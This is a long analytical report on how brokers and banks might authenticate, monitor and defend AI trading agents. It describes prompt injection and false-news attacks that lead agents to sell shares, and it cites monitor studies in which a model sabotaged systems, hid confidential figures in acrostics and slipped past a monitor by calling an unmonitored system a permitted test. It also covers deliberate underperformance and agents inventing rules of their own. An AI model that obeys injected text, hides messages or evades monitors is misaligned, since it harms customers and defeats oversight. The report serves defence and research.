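A cryptographic signature makes a name much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for this, works roughly as follows. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. With each request, its software uses the secret key to sign selected parts of the request, such as the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature against it. The check fails if someone without the secret key made the signature or changed the signed parts afterwards.

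Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same kind of signature to shopping. The signature covers the shop's address and whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can also send details that help the shop recognise the customer. Meta is developing a protocol named Poppy, meant to signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. If banks accepted it, it would address the difficulty that passwords create, but only for agents that use it.

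Web Bot Auth is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't take part. Agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign. All four of the non-participants ran on the user's own computer in the tests. That may be part of the difficulty, since a company can protect a secret key far more easily on its own servers than in software on many users' computers.

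An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. In the Cloudflare test, the only agent that failed to complete the tasks was the one on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Developers have little reason to identify their agents as long as banks and shops use that information mainly to turn agents away. They would have more reason if a signature gave an agent access that it could not get with a password, such as a connection with its own spending limit. Schwab's pilot already gives agents that identify themselves a connection, but one that can't move money.

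Even if every agent signed its requests, the signing key would normally belong to the company that runs the agent. A signature would not by itself identify the model, which the company can change without changing the key, or record what the customer authorised. Suppose Robinhood could verify that an order to sell $80 of ROAR came from Anthropic's application. Robinhood could rule out an impostor and would know which company to contact about a problem. But the signature would be just as valid if the customer had asked for a 20/80 split, if a web page had tricked the agent into selling, or if the agent had misunderstood an instruction not to trade ROAR.

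## How much can be inferred from the orders alone?

A customer's agent account at Robinhood holds ROAR and nine other stocks. One Tuesday morning the agent reads the portfolio, fetches a price for ROAR, previews an order and sells all the ROAR shares for $300.

Robinhood's record of the sale could be the same in four different cases. The customer may have told the agent to hold the ten highest-dividend shares on a list, and ROAR has slipped to eleventh. Or the customer may have needed $300 for a car repair and asked the agent to sell something. In both cases, the agent did what the customer wanted. But the agent may instead have believed a false news story that ROAR's auditor had resigned. Or it may have obeyed text that a stranger hid in a web page to tell AI agents to sell ROAR, which security researchers call prompt injection.

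An order helps a broker choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under another. Suppose Robinhood estimated beforehand that one such sale in 10,000 follows an injected instruction. If all four causes would produce exactly this record, seeing the sale should not change that estimate.

Later events can tell the broker more, but each of them also has another possible explanation.

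| Cause of the sale | What the broker might see next | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing rule | The agent buys about $300 of another share, and makes a similar swap the next month | The agent read false news about ROAR and moved the money elsewhere |
| Need for cash | The customer withdraws about $300 | The customer noticed the spare cash afterwards and took it out |
| False news story | Other accounts sell ROAR within minutes, and the price recovers after the company denies the story | The story was true and investors overreacted |
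| Injected instruction | Several agents place the same odd order, and their customers say they never asked for it | The agents all misread the same true story |

The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence, because brokers have generally not let agents withdraw money, so it probably came from the customer. The second swap is also useful, but the broker has to wait a month for it.

### Would a longer record settle it?

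A broker with years of records would still need to assume something about the agent to infer what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for a program that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. They explain behaviour using a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows only the behaviour, π, and has to work out both p and R from the equation p(R) = π.

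The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any broker knows. Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into that behaviour. An agent that always sells a share after it has fallen 10% may be competent and want to limit its losses. It may also want the largest possible losses but always pick the action it values least, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

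Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. The explanation with no goal is among the simplest, and the one that reverses both the goal and the planner is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of the argument is less formal than the proof, since it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable for measuring simplicity. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply.

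Brokers make such assumptions all the time. They assume that customers prefer gains to losses and that an agent mostly tries to do what it is told. These assumptions rule out an agent that wants to lose money, but they are consistent with all four explanations of the ROAR sale. To choose among the four, the broker needs to see the agent in situations where the explanations lead to different orders. For example, an agent with a dividend rule should sell the next share that drops to eleventh place, even when there is no news about it.

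This kind of observation works best if the agent's instructions stay the same. A customer can change them in the chat at any time, and the platform can then infer little about the orders from after the change by looking at those from before it, or the reverse.

### Inferring intent from cancelled orders

Market surveillance already involves inferring intent from patterns in orders. A well-known example is detecting spoofing, where a trader places orders but plans to cancel them before anyone trades against them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

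Say HMNI is a thinly traded share priced at about $10.00, and a trader wants to buy 50 shares for a little less. The trader places an order to buy 50 at $9.98, then offers 2,000 for sale at $10.03. Other traders see the large offer and conclude that a big holder wants to sell, so they lower their prices. One of them sells the trader 50 shares at $9.98. A second later, the trader cancels the offer of 2,000.

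Each of these orders looks normal alone, and honest traders cancel orders constantly, usually because the price has moved. Surveillance software therefore looks for the combination of a large order on one side of the market, a small order on the other, and a cancellation of the large order soon after the small one trades. Repetition matters most, because a trader might do this once by coincidence, but one who does it 200 times probably planned it. This inference assumes that someone with an honest purpose would have no reason to act this way every time.

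An AI agent could have such a reason. A customer might own 2,000 shares of HMNI and tell the agent, "Buy another 50 if you can get them at $9.98, or sell the lot at $10.03, but don't do both." The agent places both orders and cancels one as soon as the other trades. A person cancelling by hand would sometimes be slow or forget. The agent cancels promptly each time, so the record of its orders looks like spoofing even though the customer's instruction was honest.

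*Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, 2026) proposes treating unusual consistency as a warning sign. Human customers trade too much after losses, freeze when prices swing and favour round numbers, and brokers' risk desks have learned to expect this. An agent built to exploit a delay in a broker's prices would do so every time the delay occurred. Koltsova is a marketer and gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. However, an agent that buys $50 of the same fund every Friday is just as consistent. A narrower pattern, such as trading only in the half-second when the broker's price is out of date, might justify suspicion.

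Agents' orders may also be less regular than Koltsova expects. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so an agent that asks the model about every trade will vary the timing and size of its orders. If the model instead writes a trading script once and the customer's computer runs it, the orders will be as regular as those of any older trading program. Speed also depends on which method the agent uses. A model usually needs seconds to answer, which is fast for a customer trading by hand but very slow for a trading algorithm. A broker that tuned its alarms to either kind of trader could easily misjudge an agent.

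### Unconnected accounts that trade alike

Dealers have told Koltsova that they see the "same timing, same size, same reaction to price" in accounts with no known connection. Before 2026, a surveillance team would have suspected one person using several accounts, or several people trading by agreement. Now the customers may simply have connected the same model, which is responding to the same news.

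Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, show that agents can all trade in the same direction without communicating. They simulated markets of 15 agents, each with its own cash, shares and investment aim, such as steady income or opportunistic trading. No agent received the others' reasoning or knew which models they used. A company then announced that it would issue new shares to raise money. Over the next three rounds of trading, all-Mistral markets had only buy orders and all-Qwen markets had only sell orders, in all 30 runs of each. In markets with equal numbers of Mistral, Qwen and Llama agents, orders were one-sided in only 4 of 30 runs.

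The agents in a one-sided market didn't necessarily all agree, because some chose not to trade. Which agents trade can depend on the wording of the news. In a second test, a company announced layoffs, and adding explanatory text to the announcement raised Mistral's share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, though a third of the agents ran on Mistral throughout. All three models are small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their preferences probably don't carry over to the models that brokers' customers use. The study is good evidence that a shared model can align orders, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

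Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainder was still correlated between models, more strongly for models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the result comes from only seven models, which form 21 pairs.

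Ross and colleagues use a standard formula to show why adding more models doesn't cancel out the shared part:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single model's remaining behaviour, N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between them. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In their data σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore cut the variance by only about half, as two independent models would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

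Shared information can push all the agents into the same mistake. In another experiment by Ross and colleagues, every agent received eight comments per round containing a false claim that the displayed fair value of a share was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up entirely of such agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price towards its true value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the comments combined false news with an instruction, they resemble two of the four causes of the ROAR sale at once. A broker that saw a hundred agents sell ROAR in the same minute would have good reason to look for a common source, but couldn't tell from the orders whether that source was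 true, false or malicious.

How many retail accounts share a model is unknown. Claude was included in nine of the ten launches that Chmiel counted, but that doesn't show its share of orders. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in financial markets, considers it plausible that shared models could produce correlated signals, and that agents could learn to collude by trading with each other repeatedly, without exchanging messages. Correlation from a shared model is simpler because the agents don't have to learn anything or benefit from acting together.

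To tell these apart, a broker can check whether the accounts share a bank account, an address or a device, and whether one of them regularly profits from the others. It can also check whether the accounts still trade alike on days without news, when a common reading of the news would be a weaker explanation. If only customers of one application sold ROAR, a shared model becomes more likely, but so does an injected instruction that works only on that model.

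### What does a monitor lose without the reasoning?

AI companies have tested how well a monitor can judge an agent from its actions alone, compared with a monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning trace. OpenAI published one set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) and repeated them on a newer model, Astra, for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra did a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done.

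In some tests, Astra received a hint and the monitor had to judge whether it had changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps Astra had used to solve a problem, such as a mathematical proof that needs a particular theorem. In a third group, it had to judge a measurable property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scored the monitors by g-mean², which is normally the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of good cases cleared, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

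Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, both in the original paper and with Astra. OpenAI plots the scores against the length of the reasoning, so there is no single figure for the gap. The reasoning may matter less for severe misconduct, because OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough by themselves. Subtler misconduct is harder to detect from actions alone. When a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions look like honest mistakes, and a losing trade is ambiguous in the same way.

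*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in its tests, the extra text helped monitors in cases where an agent openly described a hidden task in its reasoning but its tool calls contained no sign of it. In the ROAR sale, a trace that mentioned the hidden text on the web page would be this kind of evidence.

A model's reasoning is most useful to a monitor that also sees its actions. OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal systems while doing normal coding work. Monitors that saw only the actions caught much more of the sabotage than monitors that saw only the reasoning. When a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible read both, Astra almost never got past it. In one case where it did, Astra had described switching to an unmonitored system as a permitted test, and the monitor accepted that description.

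Scores for action-only monitors can also depend on the model being monitored. They were higher for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding things. In one test, both models hid confidential quarterly figures in a conference summary. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions. A model's architecture may matter too. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested small models that can pass text through the same layers several times. On three of their eight question-answering tasks, extra passes left the reasoning about as informative as before but made the actions significantly less informative.

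Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish similar comparisons. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so readers can't directly compare their figures.

None of these tests puts a monitor in a broker's position. OpenAI's action-only monitor receives the agent's instructions, all its tool calls, what the tools returned and its final answer. For the ROAR sale, it would have had the customer's request and the web page with the hidden text, whereas Robinhood has only the calls sent to it. In the sabotage tests, OpenAI removed the instruction to commit sabotage before the monitor received the record, but the monitor still had the legitimate coding task and could compare the agent's actions with it. A broker usually has no stated task to compare with the orders. The published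 action-only scores are therefore probably higher than a broker could reach with the same kind of monitor. However, a broker can compare many customers' accounts, whereas these monitors judged one agent's record at a time.

### Ten true alerts among a thousand false ones

Even a detector much better than any of these would raise mostly false alarms, because bad orders are probably much rarer than the agents' logins in the earlier bank example. Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 orders are bad, and a detector catches 99% of the bad orders and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It would raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a hundred would be real.

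This detector would score almost 0.99 out of 1 on g-mean², because that measure doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. The broker would need a detector that wrongly flags only one good order in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than this one does, for half of the alerts to be real.

The broker could also check only the 10,000 largest or most unusual orders. If these included 8 of the 10 bad orders, the same detector would raise about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones, and it would miss the other two bad orders. The real result would probably be worse, since unusual orders are also the ones a detector is most likely to flag by mistake.

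The worst misconduct is rare or absent in OpenAI's internal coding work. The company's monitor for this work reads the full record, including the reasoning, and grades misconduct from 0 to 4. It has given the highest grade only in false alarms and in artificial cases made to test it.

At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts would take one person about four working weeks. For an order like the ROAR sale, the reviewer would start with the same few entries the detector had, and would often have to ask the customer about it. About 1,000 customers would then get a question about an order with nothing wrong, and the ten with a real problem might hear about it only after the sale had gone through.

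## Can the platform tell that an agent was manipulated by what it read?

In two of the four explanations for the ROAR sale, the false story about the auditor and the hidden instruction, text misled the agent before Robinhood received anything. The order came from the right application with a valid token, for shares that were in the account, so it would pass the checks a broker normally makes.

Misleading text can do this because a language model takes in everything as one input. The application can mark which words came from the customer and which from a web page, but *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that the model's output still depends on all of them. Anyone who controls part of the input therefore has some chance of changing the order.

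### How misleading text reaches an order

False data can manipulate an agent without containing an instruction. For example, a customer asks the agent to sell shares in any company that is in serious trouble. The agent reads an invented story that ROAR's auditor has resigned, and it sells the customer's ROAR shares. It has done what the customer asked, but it acted on false information.

A prompt injection succeeds when the model treats outside text as a request from the customer. The boundary between prompt injection and false data is blurry. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that try to be helpful by turning ordinary text into instructions on their own, for example after looking up an installation guide.

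A misleading tool description takes effect earlier, when the model uses the descriptions to decide which function to call. If the customer has also connected an outside price service that describes its function misleadingly, the model may get a price from that service instead of from Robinhood. Robinhood would notice, at most, that the agent placed an order without fetching a Robinhood quote.

Manipulation lasts longest when it corrupts an agent's memory. Some agents keep notes between chats, and a page they read may lead them to record falsely that the customer has approved a certain share or that they have already sold another. That note can affect orders weeks later. Even the application's log for the day of the order may contain nothing suspicious except the note.

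An attacker may only need to change a detail of a payment. If a customer tells an agent to pay the plumber, the agent might copy the account number from a forged invoice. The payment would then match the amount and date the customer asked for but go to the wrong recipient. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which data from the wrong source ends up in a tool call, from obeying a false instruction.

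### Tests on trading agents

False news can change an agent's decisions much more often than hidden commands do. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it prices, technical indicators and news for 15 American shares. They recorded whether it would buy, sell or hold each share, then added a few sentences to the news and counted how often the decision changed. Invented information changed it in 62% of runs, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed it in 14%. In 150 runs without any added text, the decision never changed.

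The difference makes sense because the agent's job was to trade on news. A command to abandon its strategy conflicts with that job, but an invented scandal looks like news it should react to. Two short reports of misconduct by company executives changed the decision for all 15 shares every time.

The 14% is a poor guide to the agents that customers connect to brokers. The test agent made one decision from one block of text and had no functions to call, so attacks that try to misuse functions couldn't work as intended. Leaving out those attacks raises the figure to 16%. An agent that searches the web and calls functions gives an attacker more opportunities.

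More capable models did better, but they were still easy to mislead. On the five strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored invented items in a block marked as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46% of trials when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Neither figure is an average rate, because both tests used only a few shares and the attacks that had worked best on the cheaper model.

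*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each sold its whole position after reading a single fake headline. Each also did so after reading a fake press release about the company Emulex. The same release fooled the market in 2000 and reduced Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. A broker couldn't have told from a sell order placed in those minutes whether the seller believed the tweet, and it has the same difficulty when the seller is an agent.

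Other kinds of manipulation have very different effects on the orders. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave agents $5,000 each and replayed one October's prices for about 100 large companies in technology and other industries. One agent chose its own tools, and another followed a fixed series of steps. The researchers interfered with one part of an agent at a time. The last column of this table is an inference from their results, since no broker took part.

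| What the researchers changed | Type of agent | Effect | What a broker would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | Chose its own tools | Return of 5.3%, against 11.6% with genuine news | Badly timed trades; concentration in one share similar to that with genuine news |
| The agent's main instructions | Chose its own tools | Return fell from 7.8% to 0.9%; 391 trades instead of 47 | Eight times as many orders and, at one point, nearly all the money in one share |
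| Stored record of past trades | Chose its own tools | Return fell from 7.8% to 1.9% | Ordinary-looking positions that did poorly |
| Reported holding in one share, set to zero | Chose its own tools | Return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% | The same share bought again and again |
| Reported holding in one share, set to a constant amount | Followed fixed steps | 61% loss | The same share sold again and again, well past the amount held |

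The second row of the table is the most visible case but one of the least realistic. Yan and colleagues call it prompt injection, but they rewrote the agent's main instructions directly, which a web page cannot do. Their test also left out trading costs, which would have made 391 trades more expensive. The slow losses from a corrupted trading record are more worrying for a broker, because they look like the results of a mediocre strategy.

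In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's price service with one that gave false prices. These showed that Microsoft had fallen 61% and Apple 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft and nine Apple shares. The next day the false prices recovered and the agent sold everything. On the third day it acted as if it still held the Apple shares.

A real broker might have caught the first of these orders by accident. At the false prices of $200 and $100, the shares cost $1,900, which implies that the agent had about $2,440 in cash. The reported falls imply real prices of about $513 and $250, so the same shares would have cost about $4,800, and the broker would have rejected at least part of the order because the agent didn't have enough cash. If the false prices had been only 3% too low, the order would probably have gone through and looked like any other purchase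 of shares in two very large companies.

### Which manipulated orders stand out?

Someone who manipulates an agent for money usually needs it to place an order that benefits them, and that order often leaves evidence the platform can see. At a bank, it may be a payment to a new payee. At a broker that doesn't let agents withdraw money, the attacker has to profit through the market, most easily with a thinly traded share like HMNI. The attacker buys HMNI first, gets agents to buy it too, and sells to them at the higher price. The broker can notice when an agent that normally holds shares in large companies suddenly puts most of its money into HMNI.

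When a manipulated agent makes a plausible purchase of a large company's stock, the platform has almost nothing to notice. If false news persuades an agent to put $200 into Microsoft, the order looks the same as one from a customer who likes Microsoft. An attacker would gain little from one such order, because it won't move the price. But false news can also start without anyone seeking to profit, through a joke, a misread filing or a journalist's honest mistake.

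An attacker can also spread the effect over many accounts. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that one manipulated agent with $20,000 to spend would lose only $5 to $20 by moving the price of a thinly traded share, which suggests that an attacker would need many agents to make much money. Each order could then look ordinary, and the broker would have to find the pattern across accounts.

Sometimes manipulation stops an agent from placing an order, and the broker has no record of the purchase the agent would have made. In a second set of tests by Wang and Saxena, invented events changed the agent's decision 543 times. In 60 of those cases, the agent had been about to buy and bad news made it hold instead.

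Losses aren't a reliable sign of manipulation either. Wang and Saxena fed an agent false good news every day for two months while replaying the real prices of six shares. On average, the manipulated accounts finished $1,309 ahead of the unmanipulated ones, on $10,000 of the customer's own money. Much of that difference came from Micron, which rose strongly. A customer who is ahead has little reason to complain, even though the manipulated accounts also had larger falls along the way.

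Even a clear warning sign is evidence of risk more than of manipulation. A new payee may be a fraudster or a new landlord. All three models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* sold everything in response to false news, but a customer may want to do the same if the news is true. A bank can still ask the customer to confirm an unusual payment, even if it doesn't know what the agent read.

### Why one record cannot show the cause

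Even if Robinhood somehow learned that the agent had read the hidden sell instruction an hour before it sold ROAR, this wouldn't prove that the instruction caused the sale. If the customer's dividend rule required the agent to sell ROAR that morning, it would have sold without the instruction. If the rule was to keep ROAR, the instruction probably caused the sale, but Robinhood would receive the same order in both cases.

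The question is what the agent would have done without the text. Write the agent's order as A(u, x, r), where u is the customer's instruction and other trusted input, x is the untrusted text, and r is the randomness in the model's output. Let x₀ be the same material without the suspicious part. The suspicious part changed the order if

A(u, x, r) ≠ A(u, x₀, r).

Robinhood knows the result of the left side because it received the order. It doesn't know u or r, or the part of x that came from elsewhere, and nobody has run the right side. Wang and Saxena could measure the effect of their false news because they had the agent's decision with and without it.

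Computer scientists call it noninterference when one kind of input to a system never affects a certain output. For an agent, this would mean that A(u, x, r) = A(u, x′, r) for any two untrusted texts x and x′. The idea comes from research on protecting secrets, where commands from users with a high security clearance must not affect what other users observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that nobody can check for noninterference by looking at one record of what a system did, because whether the record is acceptable depends on what else the system could have done.

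They contrast this with a rule such as "do not write to the network after reading a file", where a single record can show a breach. Similarly, a broker can check a limit of $500 a day on sales just by adding up the day's sales. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about a whole set of possible records a hyperproperty, and noninterference is one of their main examples.

A broker has millions of records, and software can check some hyperproperties by comparing them. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) presents methods for this, though the monitor may have to compare each new record with a growing store of old ones. The more serious problem is finding suitable records to compare. The broker needs two runs with the same instruction and different untrusted text, but it doesn't have the instruction or most of the text.

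Someone with the agent's full input could test whether hidden text caused a sale by running the agent with and without the text, many times each because the model's output varies. Suppose the agent sells ROAR in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in 5 of 100 without it. If the text never discourages a sale, the probability that it caused this one is (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 94%. Robinhood can't calculate this for an outside agent because it can't perform either set of runs.

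### When the customer wants the agent to be influenced

Noninterference is also too strict for most trading agents. The 20/80 customer told the agent to look at the news before trading, so the news should be able to affect the trade. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes this point with an assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who emails to request a meeting. Noninterference would forbid this, although the owner wants it.

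Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Suppose a stranger's email tricks the assistant into sending the calendar and a password reset code. Only the code counts as a leak, because the stranger could have got the calendar with a genuine request, while the reference agent would never send the code.

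Applying this comparison to orders would distinguish an injected instruction from a false story. An agent that ignored all instructions in web pages would have no reason to follow the hidden command to sell ROAR. But it would still sell because of the false story about the auditor if the customer had asked it to act on such news. Dongol's proofs cover only information leaks, and only in agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. They don't cover the Robinhood agent described at the start, whose model chooses each call as it goes.

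### Defences that need the agent's side

Some defences make a version of the missing comparison. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the customer's request replaced by a neutral task that normally requires no tool calls. If the agent makes a similar call in both runs, the call probably came from the material it read. In the ROAR case, an agent that tries to sell ROAR when nobody has asked it to trade is probably following the hidden text. On a standard set of injection tests with GPT-4o, a version of MELON that also adds protective text to the prompt cut the attack success rate to 0.32%, while the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks.

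Robinhood couldn't run MELON on an outside agent. The method needs the customer's request, everything the agent has read and all its previous actions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender has complete access to the agent. MELON would probably also miss the false auditor story, which contains no instruction for the second run to follow.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another approach, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. One model writes a plan from the customer's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot call any functions. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

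For the 20/80 customer, the plan might be to fetch the portfolio, work out the two trades, ask the second model whether the news is a reason to wait, and then trade or stop. The second model can return only yes or no, so a hidden instruction to sell everything cannot reach the order function. It could still change the answer, which would delay a trade or let through one the customer would have wanted to delay.

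This protection weakens as the customer leaves more decisions to the model. Robinhood gives a sample request for a portfolio of little-known companies, based on news and industry reports. Any useful plan for that request lets untrusted text affect the choice of shares, because the second model has to return company names and a misleading report can put the wrong names on the list.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how far the agent can trust it. Once the model's input contains untrusted data, FIDES blocks actions with serious consequences. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from trading after it had read the news. FIDES therefore keeps some untrusted data out of the main model's input and has a separate model extract what the task needs. Garby and colleagues point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that the mathematical guarantee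 for FIDES applies to one particular agent design, so a developer who changes the design can't assume it still holds.

Timing is another reason these defences belong in the agent application. Dongol proves that permanently withdrawing the functions an attacker could misuse prevents additional leaks if it happens by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction produces a single call. Robinhood could withdraw its order function at any time, but it doesn't know when an agent opens a web page elsewhere. Robinhood runs the application for Robinhood Agents, so it could use any of these methods there.

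False news needs a different kind of defence, because the agent has to find out whether the story is true. Wang and Saxena tested a setup in which three analyst models reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trader. This cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated among themselves instead, the rate was 74%, apparently because they persuaded each other that the false story was true. Even the better arrangement didn't check the story against an independent source, because all the analysts read the same news. None of the 15 academic trading designs reviewed in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* both tracked where a story came from and looked for a second source before trading.

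### What the platform itself gives the agent to read

The platform knows what text it gave the agent, which is one part of what the agent read. PolicyLayer's *Robinhood let AI agents trade real money* warns that someone could plant text for an agent in news, research notes or the description of a share. PolicyLayer sells a filter for agents' orders and reports no actual incident. Still, the risk exists wherever a platform passes on text that outsiders wrote. A bank's list of transactions often includes a message from the sender, so a stranger might get text in front of a customer's agent by sending a very small payment. On a shopping site, sellers write the product descriptions and customers write the reviews.

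A shop may even benefit from the manipulation. The Agent Payments Protocol, introduced by Google, lets an agent buy things with signed records of the purchase and the payment, called mandates. In the system that *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes, the shop's agent supplies product information and prices to the customer's agent. If that information misleads the customer's agent, the result can be a valid mandate for something the customer didn't want. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a wider analysis of the protocol. The signatures protect the details of a transaction after signing, but not the messages and tool results that led to it.

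Platforms can make their own text safer by sending numbers and fixed codes where free text isn't necessary, and by labeling the rest with its author. They can also run the missing comparison on their own text. A shop could give a standard agent a set of typical requests, with and without a particular product description, and check whether the purchases change. This wouldn't establish why one customer's agent bought something, but it could find a harmful description before many agents read it.

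Filtering is less useful against false news. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that examines only wording can't tell a false report of an arrest from a true one. In one of their tests, removing the named source or the urgent wording from a false report cut its success from 100% to zero. But true reports have sources and urgent wording too, so a broker that removed them would also make agents ignore real emergencies. Adding a phrase saying that a report was unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%. A broker that checks stories against company filings could label the ones it can't confirm.

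Accurate data from the broker may also help an agent detect a false claim from elsewhere, though the evidence is mixed. In Wang and Saxena's tests, fake panels of technical indicators never changed GPT-4o's decision, apparently because the model also had the real indicators and detected the conflict. GPT-5 also had the real indicators, but the fake panels changed its decision in 60% of cases. A broker's label on a news story doesn't help an agent that reads the story on another website.

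## How soon does drift from the customer's strategy show in the orders?

An agent can drift from the customer's strategy even if nobody has tried to mislead it. Suppose a customer asks an agent at Robinhood to buy "solid companies at reasonable prices". In the spring, about 30% of its trades are in stocks that have risen sharply over the previous three months. By autumn, 45% are. Those stocks then fall, and the customer complains about the loss.

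The cause may be drift, a gradual change in the agent's conduct without a new instruction from the customer. But the customer may have typed "you can be a bit bolder" in June and forgotten it. Or the agent may have misunderstood the request from the start, for example by taking a reasonable price to mean one that was reasonable for a fast-growing company. That would have made little difference until such companies began to rise. It is also possible that the agent did what the customer wanted, more solid companies than usual happened to be rising, and the trades turned out badly.

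Robinhood could see the same orders and loss in all four cases. The chat would show whether the customer had changed the strategy, but it might not distinguish drift from a misunderstanding.

### How an agent drifts

The application resends the history with every call, so after a few weeks the text may contain one sentence from the customer followed by hundreds of the agent's own decisions. Models tend to continue patterns they find in the text, so a few early purchases of fast-rising stocks, made for good reasons or by chance, can become examples for later ones.

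When the history gets too long, many applications replace the older parts with a summary, and the summary can leave out a condition. For example, "Buy fast-rising stocks only if profits are rising too" might become "buys fast-rising stocks". If the original sentence is no longer in the text, the model cannot recover the condition.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how past decisions turned into rules at DX Terminal Pro, a three-week event in which 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. In tests before the launch, agents justified 57% of their sales with rules that nobody had given them, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The figure fell to 3% after the developers removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the model to treat its earlier decisions as context and not precedent,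 and forbade invented thresholds. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from memory alone. Some agents also began to trade because a certain amount of time had passed, giving reasons such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago", until the developers filtered repeated observations out of the memory.

Competing goals are another cause of drift. An agent that is supposed to produce steady income may read every morning about investors who doubled their money, and those articles can influence it even if they are true and contain no instructions.

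A model provider may also update the model behind a name the customer has used for months, and eToro warns in its risk notice that such changes can affect how an agent acts "without warning". The application's developer can cause a similar change by editing the text around the customer's request. At DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of reasoning traces that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. Such an update would cause a sudden rather than gradual change, but with either kind of change the customer would have given no new instruction.

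### Simulated fund managers under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift by having language models manage a fictional investment fund. Each agent started with a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and then traded through a series of simulated quarters. The stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal, so the agent couldn't pursue both with the same money.

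In one set of tests, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal. A pension fund might complain about poor returns, for example, but no message told the agent to change its goal. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without any pressure:

Drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

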